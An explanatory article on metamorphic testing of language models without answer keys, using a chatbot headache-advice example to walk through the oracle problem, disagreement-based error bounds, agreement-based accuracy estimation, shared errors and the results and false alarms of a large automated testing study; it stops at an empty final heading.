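# Testing language models for errors when no ground-truth answer exists for each variant

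## The problem of the missing answer key

Metamorphic testing is a way to find errors in a program without a list of its correct outputs. The tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way correct outputs must be. Software engineers devised the method in the 1990s for programs such as route finders and equation solvers. Researchers now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write their answers in ordinary prose. Medical advice is an obvious place to try it because establishing a correct answer requires an expert's time.

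Consider somebody who has had a headache for three days and wonders whether to see a doctor. People might put that to a chatbot in any of these ways:

- I've had a headache for three days. Do I need to see a doctor?
- headache 3 days, dr or not?
- Is a three-day headache something to get checked?
- My head has hurt since Tuesday and it's now Friday. Should I book an appointment?
- do i realy need a docter for a hedache thats lasted 3 days
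- I'm sure it's nothing, but this headache is on its third day. Should I see someone?
- Day three of this headache and I'm getting scared. Do I need a doctor?
- Asking for my flatmate, who has had a headache for three days. Should they go in?
- How long do you leave a headache before seeing a doctor? Mine started three days ago.
- I'd rather not bother the doctor about a three-day headache. Is that all right?
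- My head has been pounding for three days. Doctor?
- Three days of headache and paracetamol isn't touching it. Do I go in or wait?

A doctor could answer any one of these in a couple of minutes, but there can be a great many of them. If the patient can be any of ten ages, either sex, and have one of five further symptoms, the twelve wordings become 1,200 versions of a single question. A hundred such questions would have 120,000 versions. At two minutes each, a doctor would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to write the answer key. Somebody would then have to check each model's replies against it.

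These figures are illustrative but not excessive. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) argues that real confidence in a language model often requires millions of test inputs, because small changes in phrasing affect the answers so much. Terragni adds that teams used to collect labelled examples to train a model and could keep some for testing. A team that builds on a ready-made model usually has no labelled examples.

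A test oracle is whatever testers use to determine if an output is right, such as a label, a specification or an expert. The oracle problem is the lack of one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as the challenge of distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input, and notes that without an automatic oracle, a human has to judge the output. Sometimes no oracle exists. In the headache example, a doctor could serve as the oracle, but consulting one 120,000 times is impractical.

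### Checking answers against each other

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way around the problem, which was to construct further tests from the ones a program had already passed. It argued that testers normally wasted these tests by setting them aside and learning nothing more from them.

One of their examples is a program that solves simultaneous equations. They introduced a small error into the program and gave it a system of equations, which it solved correctly. When they swapped two of the equations, which cannot change the solution, the program reported that there was none. Substituting the first solution back into the equations would not have revealed the error, because that solution was correct. A chatbot could fail in much the same way, advising well on one wording of the headache question and badly on the next, and a test of the first wording alone would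 miss the failure.

The usual textbook illustration came later. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) imagine a program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell by looking whether that is correct. But every angle satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the program should return the same number for π − 12 (about −8.858). If it returns −0.4121 instead, the difference is far too large to be a rounding error, so the tester can tell that at least one output is wrong without knowing the sine of either angle.

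The property doing the work here is a metamorphic relation: a rule under which, if inputs stand in one relation, the correct outputs must stand in another. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

Here f is the program, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation between the outputs. In the sine example, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). In the headache example, Rᵢ might be "x₂ asks the same thing as x₁ in other words" and Rₒ might be "both answers agree on whether to see a doctor". A violation occurs when the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs do not satisfy Rₒ. The condition n ≥ 2 excludes checks on a single output, such as whether a sine lies between −1 and 1, which are useful but are not metamorphic relations.

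The tester takes a source question, changes it in a defined way to make a variant, puts both to the program, and checks whether the two answers satisfy the relation. The relation takes thought to write, but the tester writes it only once and can then apply it to as many source questions as the computing budget allows. A variant may also depend on the first answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, gives the example of a route finder. Once the program has returned a shortest path from a to b, the tester picks a stop c on that path and asks for the shortest paths from a to c and from c to b. Their lengths should add up to the length of the first path.

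### Answers that should stay put and answers that should move

Many relations, called invariance relations, require the answer to stay the same. Misspelling "headache" does not change the patient's condition, so it should not change the advice. A directional relation requires the answer to change in a known direction, or at least not to move the other way. If the patient adds that they have a fever and a stiff neck, which together can point to meningitis, the advice must not become less urgent. It might reasonably stay the same if the model had already told the patient to go to hospital.

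*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) defines twelve directional and invariance relations for programs that predict intensive-care patients' outcomes from their records. Let f(x) be the prediction for a record x, and x′ the altered record. One directional relation requires that adding ten years to a patient's age not lower the predicted risk of death by more than 0.01, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) − 0.01. One invariance relation requires that changing the race or ethnicity field shift the prediction of sepsis onset by less than 0.05, so |f(x′) − f(x)| < 0.05.

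A relation is only as reliable as the medical assumption behind it. In a pilot on three simple heart-disease classifiers, Wu and colleagues also swapped each patient's sex, expecting no change, and counted violations in 28% to 87% of cases. But men and women differ in their risk of heart disease, so a change in the classifier's output may be correct. Wu and colleagues plan to have doctors review their intensive-care relations, but this had not happened when they ran the pilot.

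*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied the same distinction to programs that process language, explicitly drawing on metamorphic testing. It used the names "invariance test" and "directional expectation test". Both were attractive because they work on unlabelled text. A tester can change a place name in a customer's comment and check that the program still rates the comment's mood the same, whatever that rating was.

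### The record on ordinary software

Metamorphic testing has found about 295 real faults in conventional programs, according to the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues. Over 100 of them were in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, which translate the code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run. The relation used to find them is that deleting statements a given input never reaches should not change how the compiled program behaves on that input. An earlier team had tested compilers with different relations and found two faults. Metamorphic testing also found new faults in three of the seven small programs of the Siemens suite, which researchers had used for two decades to benchmark testing techniques.

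Counts of faults found do not show how many a tester misses for want of an oracle. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured that directly. They took five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines and generated 4,733 faulty copies, each with a single inserted fault. Students with no practical experience of testing had three hours of training and then up to ninety minutes per program to think of relations. They came up with 99 valid ones. (The relations also exposed three genuine faults in the published code of two of the programs, which the researchers had to correct before they could start.)

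The study set the relations against two benchmarks. At the bottom was a tester who runs random inputs and notices only crashes. At the top was a tester with a full oracle, who compares every output with that of the correct program. The score was

(faults caught by relations − faults caught by crashes) ÷ (faults caught by the oracle − faults caught by crashes),

so that 0 means no better than waiting for a crash and 1 means as good as an oracle. Depending on the program, an average of three to six relations was enough to reach 0.9. All the relations for a program together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores above 1 were possible because the variants included inputs that the oracle's random tests had missed.

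Individual relations varied widely. Nineteen of the 99 reached 0.9 on their own, while 14 did not reach 0.1. The weakest combinations tended to use relations based on the same property of the program, and sets of dissimilar relations generally caught more faults than sets chosen at random. If that carries over to chatbots, a handful of different kinds of relations would catch more errors than fifty ways of misspelling the headache question.

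It is much less clear whether a few relations would also suffice for language models. Liu and colleagues explain why they suffice for conventional programs with an analogy. Suppose the correct program computes a polynomial f of degree n and the faulty one computes a different polynomial g of degree m. Then f − g has at most max(m, n) roots, so the two programs agree on at most that many inputs. With a million possible inputs and a degree of five, a single random input exposes the fault with a probability of at least 0.999995. This is not a proof, because it compares outputs with known correct values, which a relation does not supply. It also assumes that programmers make small mistakes, so that a faulty program closely resembles the correct one and fails on almost every input. Terragni describes the failures of language models as potentially sparse and subtle. If a model advises well on 1,190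 versions of the headache question and badly on ten, a few relations tried on a few questions could easily miss the bad advice.

### What changes with a language model

Two paragraphs of advice are harder to compare than two numbers, which either match or don't. One reply might tell the patient to see a doctor within the week, and another to book an appointment if the pain has not gone by Monday. A person or a program has to decide whether these amount to the same advice. Terragni and his co-authors used an automatic measure of similarity to compare replies, and he concedes that the measure in effect became part of the oracle. When the measure is wrong, the tester either gets a false alarm (a reported violation where the model made no mistake) or misses a real violation.

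Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers from one run to the next. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, notes that some of this run-to-run variation can persist even at settings that should remove the randomness, because of the hardware and the way the software runs on it. A violation may therefore be due to chance. Suppose a model recommends a doctor in 80% of its replies to the headache question, however the patient phrases it. If it is asked once in each of two wordings, the replies will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the wording has no effect. A test can also miss a violation, since a relation that holds on one attempt may fail on the fifth. Zheng and colleagues recommend running each test repeatedly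 and comparing whole distributions of answers.

The hardest change concerns the relations themselves. It can be proved that sin(x) equals sin(π − x), but whether two sentences ask the same thing is a matter of judgement, and the list of headache questions shows how easily that judgement goes wrong. A doctor can learn something about the pain from the word "pounding", and can learn that a treatment has failed from hearing that paracetamol "isn't touching it". If a model gives those two patients different advice from the rest, it may be responding to a real difference that the tester missed. Zheng and colleagues point out that a relation that is too weak misses important failures, while one that is too strong produces false alarms.

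None of this makes the method useless on language. Cho and colleagues, in the course of some 560,000 automated tests, gave GPT-4 two sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. The model answered that it neither followed nor conflicted. Given a paraphrase, it answered that it did follow. If the paraphrase was faithful, one of those answers had to be wrong, and the researchers could flag the pair before working out which. (The first answer was the right one. The second sentence had a man performing, and for all the first one showed he might have been playing at home.)

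A tester with no answer key for the headache question can still gather evidence in three ways. The first is to compare the model's answers across wordings and across added symptoms, which needs expert time only to check that the relations are sound. The second is to ask the model the question many times in the same wording to measure how much its answers vary. A difference between two wordings means little unless it exceeds that variation. The third is to ask a doctor to answer one version carefully, which provides the only evidence from outside the model. Where an invariance relation holds, the doctor's answer to the source question is also the right answer to the variant.

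## What disagreement proves, and what agreement does not

Suppose a chatbot tells one patient with a three-day headache to see a doctor, but tells another, who asked the same question in different words, that there is no need. Both questions have the same right answer, so at least one reply is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this reasoning to test chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgments that nobody could mark directly. A disagreement does not show which reply is wrong, and both may be.

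Counting such conflicts gives a minimum error rate. If a tester asks a model 100 questions in two wordings each, and the two answers differ on 18 questions, then at least 18 of the 200 answers (9%) are wrong. In general, the error rate e is at least half the disagreement rate d, or e ≥ d/2.

More wordings give a stronger result. Suppose the model answers twelve versions of the headache question. Seven replies recommend seeing a doctor this week, three recommend waiting, and two recommend going to hospital at once. If only one of these is the right advice, at most seven replies are right, so at least five of the twelve (42%) are wrong. In general, the error rate e is at least 1 − m, where m is the share of the most common answer. For a set of questions, the tester averages this minimum over the questions. Counting by pairs would have given a lower minimum of 31%, which is half the share of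 pairs that differ (41 of 66, or 62%).

The most common answer is not necessarily the right one. If the patient needed to go to hospital, ten of the twelve replies were wrong.

The minimum also holds when the disagreement comes from run-to-run variation. The model in the earlier example recommends seeing a doctor in 80% of its replies, whatever the wording. At least one reply in five is therefore wrong, whichever advice is right. Fluri and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust a model for high-stakes decisions if it often contradicts itself through randomness alone.

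### When more than one answer is acceptable

Both minimums assume that the right answer stays the same across variants and that only one answer is acceptable. A tester can protect the first assumption by choosing variants carefully. The second depends on the question, and many requests for medical advice have more than one acceptable answer. A doctor might be equally happy with "see someone this week" and "book an appointment if it still hurts on Monday". If a model alternated between the two, its answers would disagree half the time even though none of them was wrong.

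The rule for many variants can allow for more than one acceptable answer. If k answers are acceptable, the number of correct replies is at most the combined size of the k largest groups, so the minimum error rate is 1 minus the combined share of the k most common answers. In the headache example, two acceptable answers would reduce the certain errors from five to two, and three would reduce them to none. But the tester has to know k, which already requires a medical judgement.

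Even when a question has a single answer, two responses can differ without either being wrong. Experts who re-marked models' work for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that automatic graders had rejected correct solutions because they were in an equivalent mathematical form or followed a different convention. Other problems left out an assumption needed to tell which answer was wanted. Sometimes the standard of correctness is in doubt. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives the example of a defendant who committed the crime when the evidence is too weak to convict. The correct verdict is "not guilty" in law but "guilty" in fact, so a judge and a jury could differ and each be right by one of the two standards.

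A tester can keep the guarantee by counting only pairs of answers that cannot both be acceptable. "Go to hospital now" and "there is no need to see anyone" are not both good advice for the same patient. Half the rate of such contradictions is still a minimum error rate, though a lower one than if every disagreement counted. Fluri and colleagues make the same trade by testing mainly relations that always hold. They may find fewer errors, but every violation of such a relation is a real error.

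### From agreement to accuracy

A model with a guaranteed minimum error of 9% might be wrong 9% of the time or 60%. Narrowing that down takes an assumption about how its mistakes fall. The simplest is that every answer is a yes or a no, and that each is wrong with the same probability p, whether or not the other answer is wrong. Two answers then differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

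d = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

A disagreement rate of 0.18 is consistent with an error rate p of either 0.10 or 0.90, because a model that is wrong 90% of the time agrees with itself as often as one that is wrong 10% of the time. To choose between the two values, the tester has to assume that p is below 1/2.

Two sources with different error rates, such as two different models, pose a further problem, since there is one agreement rate and there are two unknowns. A third source solves it. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two yes/no sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of questions that both get wrong, their agreement rate is

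a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

With independent errors, e₁₂ is simply e₁e₂, and the equation rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the two equations that involve source 1 and dividing by the third cancels everything to do with sources 2 and 3:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose nobody has marked any answers, but we know that sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and so e₁ is 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.20 for e₂ and 0.30 for e₃.

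The idea came from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often the people who compile patients' records make errors, without knowing the true responses. Their method first estimates the truth about each patient from the observers' answers, then uses those estimates to calculate how often each observer mistakes one answer for another. It repeats both steps, now giving more weight to the reliable observers, until the estimates settle. Statisticians have since applied the same model to diagnostic tests, treating each test as an observer.

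*BayesPath* (2026) applied a version of the method to a problem close to that of variants, in which a single AI model read many views of each tissue slide. Without labels, the method identified the model's main misreadings, such as mistaking heart for muscle. It treated all the readings of one slide as a single observation, so repeated readings did not count as independent evidence.

Platanios and colleagues checked their estimates against labelled data from NELL, a system that sorts phrases from the web into categories such as "city" and "fruit". Its classifiers used different evidence, such as the adjectives or the verbs that occur with a phrase. The three-source formula missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates fell outside the range from 0 to 50%, where the true rates had to lie. A second method selected the error rates that fitted the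 classifiers' agreement while keeping their errors as independent as possible. With four classifiers, it missed by half a point. On a harder task with brain scans, it missed by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and by 11 points with four.

These are good results, but they came from classifiers that a team had tried to make independent. Even so, the rate of joint errors differed from the rate predicted under independence by about eight times that predicted rate, on average. There is much less reason to expect independence from twelve wordings of a headache question put to one chatbot than from adjectives and verbs.

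### Why disagreement sometimes equals error

Agreement between models can indicate their accuracy even when their errors are not independent. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image-recognition networks on the same pictures, changing only random details such as the order in which the networks saw them. The disagreement rate of two such networks could range from zero, if their errors always coincided, to twice their error rate, if their errors never did. In one experiment the networks were wrong on 33.5% of new images and disagreed on 30.2%, so the disagreement rate was a fair estimate of the error rate.

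Jiang and colleagues trace this to calibration, which here means that when 80% of the networks give an answer, that answer is right 80% of the time. Their proof also applies to the headache example. On yes/no questions where 80% of a model's replies recommend a doctor, two replies differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the model is calibrated, seeing a doctor is the right advice for 80% of those questions, and 20% of the replies to them are wrong. It is the wrong advice for the other 20% of questions, and 80% of the replies to those are wrong. The overall error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

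But the replies would look the same if the model were not calibrated. If seeing a doctor were the right advice for every one of those questions, the error rate would be 20%. If it were right for none of them, the error rate would be 80%. The disagreement rate would be 32% either way. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) therefore call the approach circular, because a tester needs labels to find out if the networks are calibrated on the new data, and the method was meant to avoid needing labels. They also found that calibration gets worse where the networks disagree more, which is where a tester would most want the estimate. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of the criticism.

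Calibration is not necessary either. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example in which two classifiers each get two of four items wrong, with one mistake in common. They agree on two of the four items, so their agreement equals their accuracy, although the second classifier is badly calibrated. By the agreement formula above, agreement on yes/no answers equals the first source's accuracy exactly when e₂ = 2e₁₂, that is, when the first source also makes half of the second source's errors. The tester cannot determine that proportion from the answers.

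### Errors that the answers share

*Co-Validation* (2004) made the role of shared errors explicit. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, let the error rate vary from one question to another. If a yes/no question x has error rate eₓ, two independent attempts at it differ with probability 2eₓ(1 − eₓ). Averaging over all the questions gives

d/2 = e − average of eₓ².

Questions that a model always gets wrong have eₓ = 1. They add the same amount to the first and second terms, so they contribute nothing to disagreement.

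Suppose a model gets the same fifth of the questions wrong every time and gets each of the others wrong 10% of the time, independently. Only the others produce disagreement, so the disagreement rate d is 0.8 × 0.18, or 14.4%. The guaranteed minimum error rate is half of that, 7.2%, but the true error rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%.

| How the model errs | Disagreement | Guaranteed minimum error | Estimate assuming independence | True error |
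|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time on every question | 18% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Always wrong on a fifth, wrong 10% of the time on the rest | 14.4% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 28% |
| Always wrong on a fifth, never wrong on the rest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A tester who ranked these models by how often each model's answers disagree with one another would rank the first model worst, although it makes the fewest mistakes. The minimum error rates in the table are all correct, but those in the second and third rows are too low to be of much use.

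In experiments on sorting newsgroup posts and similar tasks, Madani and colleagues found that disagreement usually did not underestimate error by a wide margin. But they trained the classifiers in each pair on different halves of the data, and they note that as training sets grow, learners tend to make the same errors. Two replies from one chatbot share all of their training. Asking several chatbots does not reliably solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of fifteen models did worse than the best single model.

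Statistical methods that infer the truth from agreement can also mistake a shared error for the truth. Spencer describes three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true condition was known. An agreement-based model estimated that the first test wrongly flagged 12.9% of people with normal hearing, but the real figure was 40.1%. Spencer's explanation, which extends an earlier result by the statistician John Uebersax, is that under common conditions the model in effect constructs its hidden "truth" to minimize the tests' error rates.

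A tester may not be able to detect the shared errors and correct for them. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four medical tests, two of which tended to err together. The standard checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and in 50% to 65% of cases they flagged a pair that was independent.

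Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a limit on what any such method can do without further assumptions. They give two models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept only the false claim, they also share an error, but the same answers would be correct if the other claim were true, so the error can't be detected from the answers alone. Unlabelled answers can therefore certify a shared error only when both models accept both claims. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten pairs out of 100, and in six of those ten they both accept the true claim as well. The certified rate is then 6%, and the other four shared errors go undetected.

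The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that gives the same advice for all twelve wordings. Its error rate could be 0% or 100%, and testing more wordings will not show which if the advice stays the same.

### What one verified answer adds

If a doctor answers one version of the question, and the variants don't change the right answer, that one reference answer can be used to mark all twelve replies. In the earlier example, where the replies split seven, three and two, the error rate was at least 42%. It is exactly 42% if the doctor says "this week", 75% if the doctor says "wait", and 83% if the doctor says "hospital". A reference answer would also expose the errors of the models that Gorbett and colleagues describe, because it would establish which of the two claims is true.

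A verified answer settles only one question and its variants, but checking a few questions can reveal consistent errors. If the model is always wrong on a fifth of questions, a doctor who answers ten chosen at random has an 89% chance of including at least one of those (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At two minutes each, answering 100 questions would take a little over three hours and provide the answers needed to mark 1,200 replies. Medical statisticians use a similar compromise when tests may share errors. *Latent Class Analysis*, on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, presents a partial gold standard, with verified results for some patients, as an alternative to relying on the statistical model alone.

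The doctor needs to answer some questions on which the model's replies all agree, as well as the disagreements, which are known to contain mistakes. Suppose we put 100 questions to the model in the second row of the table, in twelve wordings each. About 43 questions would get twelve identical answers. These are the 20 that the model always gets wrong and about 23 that it happens to get right every time. (The example is harsh, because there are no questions that the model is certain to get right.) A doctor who saw only the other 57 questions would find many wrong replies but none of the unanimous errors.

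## Automated tests on unlabelled text

Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests to measure how many of a real model's errors lead to disagreement and how many stay hidden because the model repeats them. They took text that had correct labels, looked for violations without using the labels, and then used the labels to see which errors the violations had missed.

*METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), an earlier and smaller project, tested ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM with thirteen kinds of text change, from swapped letters to replaced sentences. It defined relations as templates that a program could fill in, some requiring the same answer after a change and others a different one. For long outputs such as summaries, the templates used a measure of distance instead of "same" and "different". The program could generate hundreds of relations by combining templates, changes and tasks, but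 nobody checked by hand whether the violations it reported were real mistakes.

### Building half a million tests

Cho and colleagues first collected relations that other researchers had published. They looked through 1,024 papers published up to June 2024 and found 44 that defined relations for language, the earliest from 2018. These contained 191 different relations for 24 tasks. Most require the answer to stay the same, and the next largest group requires it to differ. The collection is uneven, with 20 of the 32 relations for judging the mood of a text coming from a single paper.

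The researchers turned 36 of the relations into working tests and applied them to four tasks:

- answering a question from a supplied passage, or replying "unknown" if the passage does not contain the answer;
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (inference);
- scoring how positive or negative a film review is (sentiment);
- naming the relation between two people or things in a passage (relation extraction).

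The researchers drew 1,000 items at random from a public data set for each task. They used ordinary code for simple changes, such as adding spaces, imitating typing errors or appending an unrelated sentence. For paraphrases and other changes that need some understanding of language, they gave instructions and a few examples to Hermes 2, an openly available model. Where a task had two parts, such as a passage and a question, they changed each part separately, then both together.

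Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. They acknowledge that using Hermes 2 both to write variants and to answer them may have biased the results, and they checked its rewriting only informally. All three models are now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but how the tests succeeded and failed is still instructive.

Inference answers were easy to compare because the model had to choose one of three words. Two sentiment scores counted as equal if they were within 0.1 of each other. For free text, a small language model converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. It treated two answers as the same at a similarity of 0.8 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. The researchers chose these thresholds after inspecting a trial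 set by hand. The thresholds reduced false alarms but missed 25% of the real violations in that set.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the software, gives an example with a later model, GPT-4o. The model was given a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which geological features glaciers form. It replied "unknown", but when the program added a few stray spaces to the text, it replied "cirque". Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage does not mention this and the instructions allowed no outside knowledge, so "unknown" was the right answer.

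### What the violations caught

On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The rate varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

The 80% belonged to a relation that swaps two things in a one-way relationship. For example, if a model has said that Anna is Ben's mother, it should give the reverse relationship when asked about Ben and Anna. Two relations about chains of inference were at the other end of the range. One of them holds that if sentence A implies B, and B implies C, then A must not contradict C. This forbids only an outright contradiction, so a model can satisfy it while making many other mistakes. The models broke it in almost none of about 3,000 tests, yet according to the labels their source answers were wrong in 27% of those tests.

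Cho and colleagues then compared every source answer with its label. The results fell into four groups, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

| | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in 37% of tests. In 10% of all tests, the source answer was wrong and the relation was broken, so the tests flagged roughly a quarter of the wrong source answers. Cho and colleagues suggest that in the rest, the model usually made a similar mistake on the variant. Such consistent errors do not add to disagreement.

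A quarter is also a high estimate for medical advice. In question answering, the task closest to a patient's message, the tests flagged only about one wrong source answer in eight. These figures are for one relation at a time. Applying thirty relations to the same question would give a tester thirty chances to catch a mistake, but the extra chances would help little if the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

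Cho and colleagues are most interested in the 11% of tests in which the model answered the source question correctly but the relation was still violated. If the violation is real, the model must have answered the variant incorrectly, which the source question's label alone could not reveal. They conclude that the two methods complement each other.

The published shares also allow a less encouraging comparison. If violations pointed to questions that a model finds hard, source answers should be wrong more often where the relation was broken than where it held. Within each task, they hardly were:

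| Task | Tests with a violation | Source answer wrong, relation broken | Source answer wrong, relation held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| Inference | 17% | 32% | 28% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 19% | 18% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 88% | 86% |

The shares behind the last two columns are rounded, so gaps of a few points may mean nothing. Over all the tests together there appears to be a clear difference, 48% against 34%, but most of it arises because relation extraction has both the most violations and by far the most answers marked wrong. (The models were not really wrong 87% of the time on that task. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", and the data set may list only one of the two.)

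So a violation in this experiment was poor evidence about whether the model had answered the original question correctly, and better evidence about its answer to the variant. The model could answer a clean question correctly and then get it wrong when it contained stray spaces or a typing error. That matters a good deal if real users make typing errors, but it is less help to a tester who wants to know which ordinary questions the model gets wrong.

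### Why nearly two in five alarms were false

To find out how many violations were real faults, three of the authors divided up and read 967 of them, taking three violations from nearly every combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real faults. This sampling gave a relation with a handful of violations as much weight as one with thousands, so the 62% describes a typical relation, and the share among all violations could be higher or lower. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

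If only 62% of the violations are real, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops from 9% to between 5% and 6%. By comparison, 37% of the source answers were wrong according to the labels.

The most common cause of false alarms was changing the text too much or too little. One program that imitates spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. A model that no longer answers "Santiago" has not necessarily made an error, since a person might not understand the question either. Misspellings can also produce a different word. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its spelling test by changing "I'm so tired" to "I'm so tried".

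A test can wrongly fail a model when the answer is supposed to change but the edit doesn't change the question's meaning enough. Racharak and colleagues use a relation in which negating a question should reverse its answer. Their example changes a question about whether it would be "common" to find a penguin in Miami into one about whether it would be "not uncommon". The two negatives cancel out, so the right answer is "no" both times, and a model that gave it both times would fail the test.

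Whether a change in wording is harmless can depend on how the model has to answer. As Cho and colleagues point out, a model that scores sentiment on a scale may be right to raise the score if a reviewer calls a film "superb" instead of "great". A model that can only answer "positive" or "negative" should give the same answer for both. Similarly, if a patient writes "awful headache" instead of "bad headache", a small rise in estimated urgency might be reasonable, but a switch from "wait" to "go to hospital" would need more explanation.

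The other main source of false alarms was the comparison of answers. In question answering, 31% of false alarms came from replies that meant "unknown" in other words, which the similarity measure failed to match. In relation extraction, 24% came from answers that differed but were both correct. For example, a model might describe Charles II's relation to Charles I as "son" one time and "successor" the next. Inference had no such failures because the model could choose only from three fixed words. A tester of medical advice could similarly ask the chatbot to pick one of a few levels of urgency, but the test would then no longer cover the prose that patients read.

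Only one of the 967 violations came from a relation that made no sense for the text. The relations were generally reasonable as stated but went wrong when a program applied them. A program can compute π − x exactly, but to "replace keywords with unrelated terms" it has to determine which words are keywords and what counts as unrelated.

Cho and colleagues describe their false-alarm rate as comparable to those of earlier work on language software. This is slightly generous, because only two of the fifteen earlier studies they list reported a rate above 38%, even for their worst relation or system, and several stayed below 10%. But those studies tested different programs with different relations, so the comparison cannot show whether language models cause the higher rate. Terragni, looking back on the results a year later, attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language and thinks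 language models make the problem neither better nor worse.

### Running the failures again

Some violations could also have been due to chance, so Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failing tests nine times with the same variant. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern.

However, 38% of the violations occurred in half the runs or fewer, and 8% never occurred again after the first run. An occasional contradiction is still a mistake, but a tester who ran every test twice would get noticeably different lists of failures. The researchers lacked the resources to rerun the tests that had passed, so they could not count the violations that the first run missed.

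Overall, running the tests ten times did not separate real faults from false alarms. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real ones and 23% of the false ones failed every time. The rate for false alarms depended on their cause. Where the change had damaged the question, 46% failed all ten times, because a garbled phrase like "the apitpul of Chile" is just as puzzling on the tenth attempt as on the first. Where the comparison of answers was at fault, at most 11% did, because the model often worded its reply differently and the two answers then matched. Repetition can therefore weed out false alarms caused by bad comparisons, but it makes those caused by bad variants look more convincing.

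Zheng and colleagues' survey of work up to April 2026 found that researchers often run each test only once or a handful of times. They describe AgentAssay, a system for testing AI agents that allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. They also ask researchers to record the model version, instructions and settings, because a company can change a commercial model without announcing it, which may make earlier violations impossible to reproduce.

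Reruns cannot correct for test data that the model saw in training. Cho and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes handled badly garbled text surprisingly well, probably because their training data included the public data sets. The models would then look more consistent than they are on new questions. Zheng and colleagues recommend generating new source questions from abstract patterns instead of taking them from public collections. For the headache example, that would mean inventing new combinations of age, symptoms and duration, which takes little effort as long as nobody has to answer the questions.

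### Searching for relations that find more

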